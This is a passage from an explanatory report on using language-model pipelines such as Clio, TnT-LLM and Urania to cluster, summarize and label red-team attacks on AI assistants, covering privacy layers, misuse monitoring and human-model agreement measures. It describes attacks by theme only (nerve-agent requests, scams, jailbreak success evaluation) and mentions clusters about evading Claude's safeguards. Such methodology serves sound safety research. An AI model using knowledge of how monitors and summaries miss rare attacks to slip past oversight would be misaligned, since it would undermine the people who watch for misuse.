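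The number of categories that suits one dataset may not suit another. A model asked for ten categories will split some themes in an attack set that has six large ones, and combine unrelated themes in a set that has thirty. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) instead lets the user set a range for the number of clusters and describe the kind of grouping wanted. A team of model agents then inspects the texts and adjusts the grouping. On seven public benchmarks, the method's average score for agreement with the reference groupings was 47% higher than that of the best earlier method, but a new set of attacks has no reference grouping to compare against. The user still has to choose the range, and a high one would suit a red team that wants rare harms to show up.

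### Names that change after the members are chosen

Step 6 is useful because the model proposes each category before clusters are assigned to it, so the original name may describe the final group badly. *Urania*, the differentially private variant, also renames its upper clusters after the final assignment.

But the model assigned clusters to each parent under its old name. In the invented tree, it placed the will cluster under "Deceive partners and relatives to obtain money", which was a tolerable fit. It might not have placed the cluster under the new name, "Write romance and family-emergency scam messages", but Clio assigns clusters only once before renaming the parents and going on to the next level. K-means, by contrast, reassigns the points every time the centres move, which is how attack 12 changed groups. Assigning the clusters again under the new names would show how many no longer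 fit.

Renaming also doesn't use a contrast set like the one that keeps the names of base clusters distinct. The model sees only the names of a parent's children, so two parents can end up with overlapping names even though step 4 removed the overlaps.

The examples that Tamkin and colleagues publish from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, show some of these effects. A question about modifying the game Minecraft belongs to a base cluster called "Assist with video game development, from coding to creative design". Its parent, "Assist with game development, design, and gameplay across platforms", is broader, as it should be, but the top category above that has the same name as the base cluster and so is narrower than its own child. A question about tactics in the game Roblox falls under a top category about creating and analysing media content. The top category "Explain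 concepts and solve problems across diverse fields" contains both a philosophical question and a request for help with training a language model, and a category that vague would be of little use in a red-team report.

Such faults are fairly easy to detect. *TaxCE* (2026) has a model check every path from the top of the tree to the bottom, to see whether each step down is a sensible specialization and whether the data contain evidence for the combination. *TaxoAdapt* (2025) has GPT-4o judge whether each child is more specific than its parent and whether children of the same parent have a similar level of detail. The Minecraft path should fail either test. For *Values in the Wild*, people edited the generated names and descriptions by hand.

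The drift matters most when a red team reuses the tree. The definitions in a harm taxonomy determine what belongs in each category, but a name written in step 6 only summarizes what the category already contains. If the team sorts next month's attacks by that name, the name starts to serve as a definition, and "romance and family-emergency scams" would exclude letters like those counted there the month before.

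### Writing the list from samples

*TnT-LLM* (Wan, Safavi and colleagues, 2024) creates the categories first, without clustering the texts. A model summarizes each text in about 20 words, guided by the purpose of the analysis. A stronger model then reads the summaries in batches of 200. It drafts a list of categories with names and descriptions from the first batch, then checks the list against each further batch, notes problems and revises it. A final prompt reviews the result. Wan and colleagues compare this to stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks through small corrections from successive batches of data. A model then assigns each text to a category. Repeating the process inside each category builds a tree from the top down.

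Wan and colleagues tested TnT-LLM on conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from August to October 2023. They asked for ten categories of user intent and 25 of subject, and compared the results with k-means clusters that a model had named. Three of the researchers, who didn't know which method had produced which label, rated 200 English conversations. With GPT-4, TnT-LLM beat the alternatives in most comparisons, and its advantage was clearest for intent. For subject, some of the clustering methods did as well as TnT-LLM did when it used the weaker GPT-3.5. The researchers suggest that embeddings easily capture the subject of a conversation, while identifying its purpose takes more reasoning.

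That distinction matters for attacks because the harm often lies in the purpose. The comparison is only limited evidence against Clio, because the clustering methods in the test embedded the conversations themselves. Clio instead clusters short answers about each conversation, which should make the purpose explicit. Wan and colleagues did not test clustering on such answers.

The rating method was also lenient. For each conversation, raters saw the assigned label and another picked at random from the same list, and chose the more accurate one. Raters would easily choose "fraud" over "weapons" or "piracy" for the letter to the aunt, so the test can't show when the list lacks a better category.

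TnT-LLM allows the answer "other" or "undefined" when it assigns texts to categories. Fewer than 0.5% of the conversations received either label, which Wan and colleagues interpret as a sign that the categories cover the data. It could also mean that models seldom choose "other" when a vaguely suitable category is available. The figure doesn't show how often attacks would receive these labels, because a filter had removed harmful conversations beforehand.

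This method has difficulty with rare harms. If one attack in 200 concerns the exploitation of old people, a typical batch contains a single example. The model would have to add a category for it to a list that is already near its limit, and keep that category through about 29 batches, the number that Wan and colleagues' sample would fill. The harm has a better chance lower in the tree. Once the model works on the fraud attacks alone, pressure on elderly relatives makes up a larger share of what it reads and could become a subcategory of fraud, rather than a category of its own.

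### Trees built from distances

Tamkin and colleagues also tried building the tree without a language model, using HDBSCAN and agglomerative clustering. They found the results worse than those of the model-based method but give no figures or examples, so it is hard to tell how much worse they were, or whether the same would hold for attacks.

Agglomerative clustering merges the closest groups step by step, as in the method of Kour and colleagues, until only one is left. The order of the merges forms a tree, which an analyst can cut at any distance. With the invented positions of the twelve attacks, and with the average distance between members as the distance between groups, the merges go as follows:

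| Distance | Merge |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | Attacks 4 and 5 (private information); attacks 6 and 7 (insults) |
| 0.14 | Attacks 9 and 10 (dangerous chemistry); attacks 2 and 3 (scams) |
| 0.17 | Attack 1 joins the scams |
| 0.22 | Attacks 8 and 11 (vaccine report and eating disorder) |
| 0.27 | Attack 12 joins the insults |

Cutting the tree at 0.2 gives four sensible groups and leaves attacks 8, 11 and 12 on their own. K-means had put all three in the wrong groups. Attack 1 is still grouped with the scams because it is close to them, and only someone who reads it will notice how it differs.

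HDBSCAN looks for regions where points are dense and treats scattered points as noise. It needs no fixed number of clusters, and it produces a hierarchy because dense regions split into smaller, denser ones as the required density rises. Leaving out scattered points can exclude much of the data, and Harandizadeh and colleagues lost 29% of the 2022 attacks this way. That is a serious loss when counting known harms, but when searching for unknown ones, the excluded attacks may be the best place to start reading. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) shows that agglomerative clustering can leave items out too. It groups descriptions of features inside a language model, uses a minimum cluster size of three, and lists the concepts that belong to no cluster instead of merging them into the nearest one.

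A language model might build a better tree partly because useful categories don't always follow distances between embeddings. In *Hierarchical Text Classification with LLM-Refined Taxonomies* (2026), a model revised category trees made by people, mostly by adding intermediate levels and making labels more precise. The revised trees matched the layout of the embedding space less closely than the originals, but the researchers conclude that such trees may support better predictions.

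### Tests against human taxonomies

The most thorough recent comparison comes from software engineering. In *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) collected eight taxonomies that researchers had made by hand, for example of bug reports and of errors in generated code. They gave the same material to TnT-LLM and to CLIMB, which, like Clio, embeds the items, runs k-means, and has models name the clusters and build the upper levels. They ran each method with five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and gave it the number of levels and categories in the human version.

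Three models scored the results from 1 to 5 on twelve criteria, after a check showed that they agreed with two human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other. TnT-LLM's average was almost the same as the human taxonomies' average, while CLIMB's was about one point lower. CLIMB did worst on overlap between categories. It came close to the human taxonomy on a set of bug reports sorted by topic, where the wording indicates the category, but did less well where the category had to be inferred.

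In one example, software builds sometimes fail because a connection times out. The human taxonomy had "Timeout Issues" and TnT-LLM had "Network Connectivity and Timeout Errors", and all the models that applied these lists chose those categories. CLIMB had both "Network Dependency Failures" and "Remote Dependency Connection Flakiness", and the models split between them. Attacks pose a similar problem, since the request to play a chemist in a novel looks like creative writing and its harm has to be inferred. Clio's opening question may reduce the difficulty by asking what each item is for, which CLIMB does not do.

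TnT-LLM's taxonomies were too large. The largest human taxonomy, which covered problems in quantum software, had 92 categories over four levels. CLIMB produced 83 on average and TnT-LLM produced 307, although both had been told the intended structure. TnT-LLM was also slower and far more expensive. With GPT-5.2, its average run took 67 minutes and cost $27.34, compared with four minutes and $0.55 for CLIMB.

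Nakashima and colleagues also had three models apply each taxonomy independently and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Agreement tended to fall at deeper levels. For the quantum taxonomy, it fell from 0.47 at the top to 0.37 at the bottom with TnT-LLM's categories, from 0.65 to 0.47 with CLIMB's, and from 0.53 to 0.43 with the human-made ones. This creates a dilemma for red teams, because the lower levels name rare harms separately but have the least reliable labels. People might agree more or less often than these models did.

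Both methods recovered most of the human categories, with TnT-LLM ahead. As Nakashima and colleagues acknowledge, this measure doesn't count new categories that the researchers overlooked. For a red team, such a category might be the most valuable one in the tree. They advise trying a method on a small part of the data first, and having people concentrate on the deeper subcategories and, with clustering methods, on overlaps. For attacks, it would also be worth having people check the base clusters that fit their parents worst.

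## What summaries and privacy rules leave out

Before the tree is built, a model reduces each conversation to a sentence or two, which leaves out part of it. Clio also removes some information on purpose to protect the privacy of Claude's users. Both losses matter to a red team, which often looks for rare cases and exact details.

### Three levels of summary

A pipeline like Clio summarizes single conversations, then clusters of conversations, then the whole set. Tamkin and colleagues publish the result at each level for several WildChat conversations. In one, a user wants a caption for a short video.

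| Level | Text |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Asks for a caption for a video on why small local businesses should use video marketing |
| Conversation summary | Create a caption about the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses |
| Base cluster | "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics" |
| Middle category | "Create and optimize diverse social media content across platforms" |
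| Top category | "Develop digital marketing strategies and content for diverse business needs" |

The first summary already replaces "video marketing" with "digital marketing." The base cluster leaves out the small businesses, and the middle category also leaves out the caption.

A two-sentence summary of an attack leaves out the wording, the order of the turns and how the attacker reacted to a refusal. Clio's question about what the user wanted also leaves out the target model's replies. If two people ask how to make a nerve agent, and the model refuses one and helps the other, both attacks can get the same summary. A red team would need to ask a second question about what the model provided.

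Human reviewers judged most of Clio's conversation summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out some of the requests, though they usually kept the more harmful ones. Even a complete summary goes into only one cluster. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups ran studies with Clio, since renamed "Anthropic Insights". According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics. The 2022 workers kept to one topic per attack, so these problems would affect their data less than long records of AI agents at work.

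A cluster description leaves out the differences between the attacks in the cluster and, unless it includes counts, how common each kind is. A summary of the whole set covers only a few themes, so it leaves out entire clusters.

### Faithfulness, coverage and specificity

A summary is faithful if everything in it is true of the attacks, including any proportions it implies. Its coverage is the share of the attacks that it mentions. It is specific to the extent that it would not fit a different set of attacks equally well. Here is an invented summary of the twelve attacks:

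> Attackers mostly sought help with defrauding old people and making weapons. They also asked for hateful content and other people's private information.

The summary is not faithful. "Mostly" is wrong, since at most four of the twelve attacks (1, 2, 3 and 9) involve fraud or weapons. "Defrauding old people" may not describe any of them. Attack 1 concerns an elderly aunt but may involve no lie, while the fake bank call and the fake charity involve lies but don't mention age. This kind of error is hard to spot because "defrauding" and "old people" each come from a real attack.

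On a generous reading, the summary covers eight of the twelve attacks. It omits the vaccine report, the methamphetamine request, the eating disorder and the attempt to make the assistant admit hatred of its makers. It is also vague. "Private information" could refer to stolen medical records, but attacks 4 and 5 both concern a partner or former partner, which suggests stalking or control.

A better summary would take about sixty words: "Three attacks sought money by deception or pressure, one of them from an elderly relative. Two sought private information about a partner or former partner, two sought demeaning language about ethnic groups or immigrants, and two sought instructions for making a nerve agent and methamphetamine. The others concerned vaccine misinformation, hiding an eating disorder, and an admission that the assistant hates its makers." A summary this specific gets longer as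 the attacks get more varied, so a paragraph about 38,961 attacks has to leave some out or describe them less specifically. "Attackers made harmful requests" is accurate and covers nearly all of them, but it is too vague to act on.

Unfaithful summaries can also exaggerate harm. Anthropic warns that Clio's cluster names can sound more severe than the typical member, and that a name may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". It attributes this partly to the prompts' preference for names that clearly describe harm, and partly to Claude's tendency to name an issue, even a minor one, when asked to describe harms. A question that presupposes a problem worsens the exaggeration, because the model will find a problem in every conversation. If asked "What harm did the attacker seek?", the model would assign some harm to attack 12. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer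 such as "nothing notable". It also advises against using these clusters to measure how common a harm is.

### Clio's four privacy layers

Tamkin and colleagues count as private anything that could identify a person, a small group or a particular organization, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. Clio has four layers of protection:

1. The prompt for conversation summaries includes an instruction to leave out identifying details.
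2. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. The model that describes the clusters also receives an instruction to omit private information, according to the paper, although the naming prompt printed there contains none.
4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet audits each cluster's name and description, and Clio removes those that contain private information.

The audit scores texts from 1 to 5. A text gets 1 if it could identify an individual, 2 if it could identify a specific organization or community, 3 if it narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people, and 5 if it contains nothing identifying. Tamkin and colleagues treat 3 and above as acceptable.

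The same auditor rated privacy at three stages of processing 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, though a list of runs elsewhere in the paper gives the sample as 25,000. About 10% of the raw conversations were rated 1 or 2, meaning they contained private information. Summarizing alone cut that to about 1.5%, a reduction of about 85%. Almost all the cluster descriptions were rated 5, a few were rated 4, and none was rated lower.

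The result depends on the auditor, which is both the fourth layer of protection and the tool used to measure the result. In a separate check on 1,237 examples, it classified 98% correctly. The private examples in that check were real cluster descriptions with invented personal details added, so the figure is better evidence of the auditor's accuracy on short descriptions than on raw conversations. The test also measured only accidental leaks. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) used a local copy of Clio and synthetic medical chats to show that such layered protections, including the audit by a model, can fail against a deliberate adversary.

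The audit checks only whether a cluster could identify someone, so a cluster about nerve agents would pass. The examples in its prompt give the best rating to a discussion of suicidal thoughts and to sexual role-play without consent.

### What the rules would remove from attack data

The summarizing prompt is stricter than the audit because it forbids all proper nouns. One of the audit's examples rates questions about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris a 5, but a conversation summary is supposed to omit both names. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their privacy measures may hide clusters about some public figures and organizations.

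In red-team data, a name often identifies the target of the attack. The table shows what a red team could lose when summaries omit the names of people and groups, assuming the transcripts included them.

| Attack | Name removed | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Fake bank call | The bank | Does the model imitate some banks more readily than others? |
| 4 Home address | The former partner | Is the target a private person or a celebrity? |
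| 6 Ethnic insult | The ethnic group | Which groups does the model insult? |
| 8 Vaccine report | The vaccine or newspaper | Does the false report imitate a real publication? |

Losing the group named in attack 6 would be serious in the 2022 set because hundreds of its template attacks would then have nearly the same summary. Readers could not tell from the summaries whether the model protects some groups better than others.

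The rule also works unevenly. Among the six WildChat summaries that Tamkin and colleagues print, three contain a proper noun (England, Minecraft and the game Jailbreak). If the rule removes only some names, a count of the attacks that mention a particular group will be too low by an unknown amount. A red team could instead ask the model to keep the names of public figures, ethnic groups, products and substances, and to replace a private person's name with a role such as "a former partner".

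Requiring a minimum number of accounts per cluster can remove the work of prolific attackers. About 50 workers wrote most of the 2022 attacks, averaging more than 600 each, while the other 270 or so averaged fewer than 30. If clusters held about 100 attacks, one prolific worker could fill six alone, and Clio would discard all six, however serious the weaknesses they revealed. For the same reason, it could discard everything written by a team of five weapons experts. The minimum number of conversations could remove the small groups that Ganguli and colleagues were surprised to find, such as the one on animal abuse.

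A red team could instead print the number of authors beside each cluster's size, so that readers could discount the template attacks without losing the rest.

In newer versions of Clio, Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small to meet the minimums, so a published cluster can combine unrelated activities. Anthropic also plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially, after an audit by a group at Imperial College London. In two weeks the auditors could not identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description contained distinctive phrases from that project. Higher minimums reduce that risk but also remove more of the rare behaviour.

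Anthropic also altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters in each study before giving the data to the outside groups, mainly because those clusters described how users got around Claude's safeguards. Most clusters about what the users wanted stayed in. The caution is understandable, but a red team would find the missing clusters especially useful.

Anthropic relaxes the privacy rules for its own safety work. In safety runs, Clio skips the minimum cluster sizes and the audit, and staff can trace results back to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorized people can see these results. Among other things, staff used these runs to find a network of automated accounts that asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. The abuse was visible only in the cluster, because no single conversation broke the rules.

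Red teams have even less need for privacy rules when they analyse their own data, because the attackers are usually staff, paid workers or volunteers who know that others will read their conversations. The data may still contain some private information. Some of the 2022 attacks sought personal details, and Ganguli and colleagues found that the model had made up some of the addresses in its replies. They could not easily check other details, such as social security numbers, so they filtered possible personal information out of the public dataset.

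### Single extreme cases and links to transcripts

Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio isn't useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse". Even without privacy rules, several steps can hide such a case. Suppose a cluster contains 100 attacks that ask for a nerve agent, and the target model refuses 99 of them but gives one attacker a working procedure. The naming model sees a random sample of 50, so it has an even chance of missing that attack. If the sample includes the attack, its summary probably describes the same request as the other 99. Even if the summary mentions the procedure, a name that fits most of the cluster will leave it out.

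Averages also hide the successful attack. On the 2022 success scale from 0 to 4, the cluster's mean would be 0.04 if that attack scored 4 and the others 0, so a map coloured by mean success would show the cluster as one of the safest areas. Colouring the map by each cluster's highest score would reveal the attack with no extra work, but a few mistaken ratings would make harmless clusters look alarming.

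Reviewers eventually have to read some of the transcripts. Clio's "traces" feature links each cluster to representative conversations, but only for public or synthetic data, or for authorized staff. Representative examples help reviewers check whether a cluster's name is fair, but they are unlikely to include outliers. A red team would do better to link each cluster to a few typical attacks, a few random ones and the highest-scoring ones.

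The 2026 pilot had no such links. The outside researchers could not read the conversations behind a category, and Anthropic reports that this made errors hard to catch. The researchers had tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read everything, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected that poor phrasing had distorted the cluster descriptions.

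### Summarizing the summaries

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, published in February 2025 by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic watches for misuse of a Claude feature that operates a computer. The method keeps identifying details and restricts who can read them. An ordinary safety filter rates one interaction at a time, so it would miss a click farm, which defrauds advertisers through thousands of clicks that each look like routine software testing.

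A model first summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens, covering the user's intent and any real-world outcomes. The interactions can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The prompt defines several tiers of harm with examples, and the model assigns a tier so that staff know which reports to read first. The model is also told to flag harmful behaviour that the definitions don't mention, which is how it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

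Each report cites representative interactions. A reviewer who agrees that a report suggests a violation reads the cited interactions and a random sample of the others, in case the model cited only evidence that supports its conclusion. The summaries have the same access restrictions as the original text.

Anthropic staff compared the first-stage summaries with the originals, using both real traffic and internal red-teaming, so this is one of the few tests on actual attack data. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough, allowing for minor faults. Accuracy, meaning no invented content, roughly corresponds to faithfulness, and completeness, meaning all important aspects are captured, to coverage. Sumers and colleagues do not give the number of summaries rated, and they say the quality of the second-stage reports is harder to measure.

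Clio groups similar conversations across many people, while this method follows one person through many conversations. A red team could use it to see how an attacker changed tactics after each refusal, or to spot a dangerous request that someone had split into harmless pieces. It would also reveal the template attacks immediately. It scales less well as an overview, because if one report covers 300 attacks, the 2022 set needs 130 reports, which would also have to be summarized.

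### Differentially private summaries

*Urania* takes the opposite approach and relies on differential privacy. For any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one conversation, and any set E of possible outputs, its pipeline satisfies

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

where M is the pipeline, δ is a very small allowance and ε is the privacy budget. A small ε means that adding or removing one conversation hardly changes the probability of any output. With ε = 0.04 the probabilities can differ by a factor of about 1.04, and with ε = 5 by a factor of about 148.

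To guarantee privacy, the pipeline adds random noise wherever it uses the conversations. It computes noisy cluster centres and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. In each remaining cluster, a model assigns up to five keywords to each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and the pipeline adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model then writes the cluster's name and description from the most frequent keywords alone. Since this model never reads the conversations, the guarantee doesn't depend on it leaving out private details.

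Google's researchers measured how much topic coverage is lost to privacy protection on a public set of chatbot conversations. In the loosest setting, the private summaries covered 72.3% of the topics in the summaries from a simplified copy of Clio. In the strictest setting they covered 7.8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The first tightening of the privacy budget removed 11% of the clusters but 36% of the coverage, and the researchers could not tell which topics had gone. Rare harms are probably among them. In the strictest setting, the noise on each keyword count has a standard deviation of about 7, so a keyword that appears in five attacks can't be reliably distinguished from noise.

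Cluster names also became vaguer. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while the private pipeline put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A model that compared summaries still preferred the private ones in 62% to 70% of cases. The researchers suspect that human judges would be more likely to notice the lost detail, so a red team should be wary of letting a model judge how specific its summaries are.

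The privacy benefit was small in the one practical test, which used 100 synthetic conversations. In half of the runs, one conversation was sensitive, and a detector was used to infer its presence from the summaries. The detector scored 0.58 against the simplified Clio and 0.53 against the private pipeline, where 0.5 is chance. This was an easy test with no deliberate attack, so it doesn't show how much the guarantee would protect against a determined adversary.

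The method works better on very large datasets, where the same amount of noise matters less. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, applied it to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images and kept the total privacy budget for all their statistics at or below 0.04. Their roughly 800 clusters average about 2,500 conversations, and they dropped any with fewer than 50. Among the recreational clusters, they kept only those that matched social media trends they already knew about, so an unknown trend could not appear in the results. The 2022 attack set is about fifty times smaller, and its interesting clusters are often the small ones.

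Urania's privacy guarantee also applies to single conversations rather than to people. A worker who wrote 600 attacks gets far weaker protection, because the privacy budget for all 600 together is 600 times as large. Keeping one attack from each worker would give every worker the full guarantee, but it would leave only 324 of the 38,961 attacks.

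## How model labels compare with human coders

Even if a summary keeps everything important, the labelling model may still put the wrong label on the attack. Researchers usually look for such errors by comparing the model's labels with people's, and they do it in three ways:

- In an acceptance test, a person sees the attack together with the model's label and judges whether the label fits.
- In an independent coding test, a person who has not seen the model's label chooses one from the same list, and the researchers compare the two.
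- In a discovery test, people sort the attacks without any list, and the researchers check whether they arrive at the same categories as the model.

If the model labels the letter to the aunt "fraud", a reviewer who sees that label would probably accept it, since the letter is meant to get money unfairly. A coder who reads the letter without the label might choose "manipulation", and people who sort the whole set by hand might create a category for elder abuse. The label would then pass the acceptance test but fail the independent coding test, and the discovery test would count elder abuse as a category the model missed.

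Acceptance tests are lenient because a reviewer rejects only labels that are clearly wrong, and an attack can have several plausible labels. Seeing a label before judging the attack can also sway the reviewer.

### Measures of agreement

Suppose a person and a model each decide which of 100 attacks involve fraud, with these invented results:

| | Model: fraud | Model: not fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Person: fraud | 5 | 5 |
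| Person: not fraud | 5 | 85 |

Percentage agreement is the share of attacks that the model and the person label the same way, which is 90% here. It is high mainly because few attacks involve fraud. A model that never chose "fraud" would also agree with the person 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement two coders would reach by chance if each used the label "fraud" at random at their own usual rate. Both use it 10% of the time, so pₑ = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. For the model that never uses the label, pₑ is 0.90 and kappa is 0. Fleiss's kappa extends this measure to more than two coders.

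Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. In the example it is 0.45. Alpha works with any number of coders and with missing labels, and researchers can decide how much each kind of disagreement counts. On a scale from 1 to 5, they can count the difference between 4 and 5 less than the difference between 1 and 5. For attacks with several labels, they can use the MASI distance.

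F1 treats one side's labels, usually the person's, as the answer key. It combines precision, the share of the model's "fraud" labels that the person also chose, with recall, the share of the person's "fraud" labels that the model also chose. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. Precision and recall are both 0.5 in the example, so F1 is 0.5. F1 leaves out the 85 attacks that neither side marked as fraud, which makes it useful for rare harms.

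Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, for example a person's and a model's rankings of attacks by severity. With n attacks and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an attack's two ranks. If the model ranks four attacks in the same order as the person but swaps the two worst, the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. If the model rates every attack one point lower than the person does, the correlation is 1, because the order is the same.

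### Clio's manual review

Tamkin and colleagues checked each stage of Clio by hand. They checked its summaries on 200 conversations, half from ordinary use of Claude and half that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged as potentially harmful.

| Item checked | Sample | Result | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation summaries | 200 conversations | 96% accurate (93% ordinary, 98% flagged) | Missing requests in long conversations on several topics |
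| Cluster titles | 183 clusters | 99% accurate for ordinary clusters, 96% for flagged ones | Titles that described the harm too generically |
| Cluster assignments | 5,904 conversations | About 3% misplaced | Subtle mismatches |
| Ratings of concern from 1 to 5 | The same 200 conversations | Rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings | None reported |

Tamkin and colleagues give an example of a subtle mismatch, in which a cluster titled "analyze business case studies" contained a request to analyse a stock.

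These figures rest on few errors. The gap between 93% and 98% is about seven faulty summaries versus two, a difference that chance could easily produce. Reviewers rejected the titles of only about three of the 83 clusters of flagged conversations. The sample is too small to show how often Clio names a harm too vaguely, but vagueness was the most common reason reviewers rejected titles on the material most like red-team data.

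In the checks of summaries, titles and assignments, reviewers judged whether the model's output was acceptable. For instance, they were shown a summary and asked "whether the summary accurately reflects the exchange". For assignments, they judged whether each conversation belonged under its title, but a conversation could belong there and still fit a neighbouring cluster better. Similarly, "Write scam messages" would probably pass as a title for a cluster of fake bank calls, although a more specific title would help a red team more. Tamkin and colleagues do not report how often two reviewers agreed, so it is unclear how much their figures depended on one person's idea of "accurate".

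The ratings of concern come closer to independent coding, since the model and the reviewers scored the same conversations. But the sample made a high correlation easier to reach, because an automatic tool had already flagged half of the conversations. If the reviewers had rated every flagged conversation above every ordinary one, a model that separated the two halves but ordered each at random would still have reached a correlation of about 0.75. Ranking a set made up entirely of attacks is harder.

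Tamkin and colleagues chose a correlation because they use the scores to compare conversations. They then treated the scores as ground truth when looking for errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers. A correlation alone doesn't justify this, because it would be the same if every rating were a point too low.

### The reconstruction test

Clio's other main test used synthetic conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of the ordinary conversations and 84% of the harmful ones in the right category. The researchers wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, for the ordinary set and 18, such as drug manufacturing, for the harmful set. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful split each category into narrower topics. Claude then wrote opening requests on those topics, varying the length, tone and language, and continued the conversations. This produced 19,476 ordinary and 19,488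 harmful conversations in 15 languages.

On the ordinary set, Clio's accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English, compared with about 5% for random guessing. On the harmful set, Clio put about 3,100 conversations in the wrong category. Tamkin and colleagues publish no figures by language for that set.

Besides overlapping categories and evasive summaries, the Clio paper suggests a third possible reason for the drop to 84%. Claude may also have been evasive when it wrote the harmful test conversations. The experiment can't separate these causes. If Claude wrote a tame conversation for a harmful category, the answer key was partly wrong and Clio may have done better than 84%. Evasive summaries, by contrast, would be a fault in the labelling itself and would also affect a red team's results on real attacks.

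The researchers had fixed the categories at the second level of the tree, so the test didn't measure whether Clio could discover new ones. No human coder labelled the conversations. Claude had written each one for a particular category, and the answer key recorded that category.

In a separate run, Clio generated its own upper categories, and Tamkin and colleagues compared them with the known ones by eye. Most of the results looked sensible. Clio put the largest group of requests for help with academic cheating in "assist with academic cheating and avoiding detection", and the next largest in "conduct unethical scientific research or falsify results". It split discussions of books mostly between a category about literature and another about politics, culture and society. Without a score, it is hard to say how much of a known category can be spread across other categories before the result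 counts as a failure.

To test how well a model discovers categories of attacks, researchers would need several people to sort the same few hundred attacks separately, which would also show how much the human categories differ from one another. The closest evidence comes from the earlier comparisons with human categories for software problems and for bills in the US Congress, but a model got no credit in either for finding a useful category that people had missed.

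### How people tagged the 2022 attacks

Ganguli and colleagues sampled 500 attacks on each of two versions of their largest model, about 3% of the whole set, and had three human reviewers read each sampled transcript. The reviewers rated each attack's success from 0 to 4 and chose up to two of 20 topic tags. The researchers built the tag list from published harm taxonomies, online platforms' moderation guidelines and their own reading of the 100 most harmful conversations.

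The most common tags were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying or cheating, and bullying and harassment. "Other" was also common, which Ganguli and colleagues took as a sign that no fixed list is likely to cover everything. Several tags overlap. A request for an ethnic insult, such as attack 6 in the table of twelve, could reasonably be tagged as discrimination, hate speech or bullying, but each reviewer could choose only two tags.

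Ganguli and colleagues report agreement figures for attack success but not for the tags. With the original attacker's rating included, Fleiss's kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to success (3 or 4) or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating. Part of the first rise probably occurs because Fleiss's kappa treats ratings of 3 and 4 as disagreeing just as much as ratings of 0 and 4.

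These figures don't measure how well people agree on the kind of harm. Two reviewers could agree that an attack succeeded but choose different tags for it. They could also agree that it sought an insult but disagree on whether the assistant's mild reply counted as a success. The public dataset has a single list of up to six tags for each of these attacks, which apparently pools the three reviewers' choices, so readers can't easily tell who chose what. A model's labels could still be checked against the pooled list, but matching any one of up to six tags is an easy standard to meet.

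Some attacks also need expertise to judge. Ganguli and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to rate the harm in instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine without knowing about weapons or chemistry. When lay reviewers agree on such attacks, they could all have missed the same thing.

### Models and people on the same harmful texts

The closest recent test on red-team data covers whether attacks succeeded, not what kind of harm they sought. Wan and colleagues attacked two Llama models with 520 harmful requests each. One researcher labelled the 1,040 replies under a written guideline and counted 48 successes. The team compared these labels with those of eight automatic evaluators, which ranged from a search for refusal phrases to GPT-4o with written criteria.

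Kappa ranged from 0.21 for OpenAI's moderation classifier to 0.81 for GPT-4o when it was given criteria and asked for a yes-or-no answer. The moderation classifier missed 35 of the 48 successful attacks and wrongly flagged 45 other replies. It still agreed with the researcher on 92% of the replies because nearly all the attacks had failed, so reporting only that percentage would hide how poor its labels were.

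OpenAI's classifier has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were replies to requests for things like fake news. Other errors arose from differences over what counts as harm. Asked for fake news, one Llama model replied with an absurd story about pirates, which two evaluators flagged as violent and two others treated as parody. The written guideline required a plausible harmful consequence for fake news, but for weapons it required only that the model supply steps, even if they would not work. Another team might reasonably have drawn the line elsewhere, and because the study had only one human coder, it can't show how often people would disagree.

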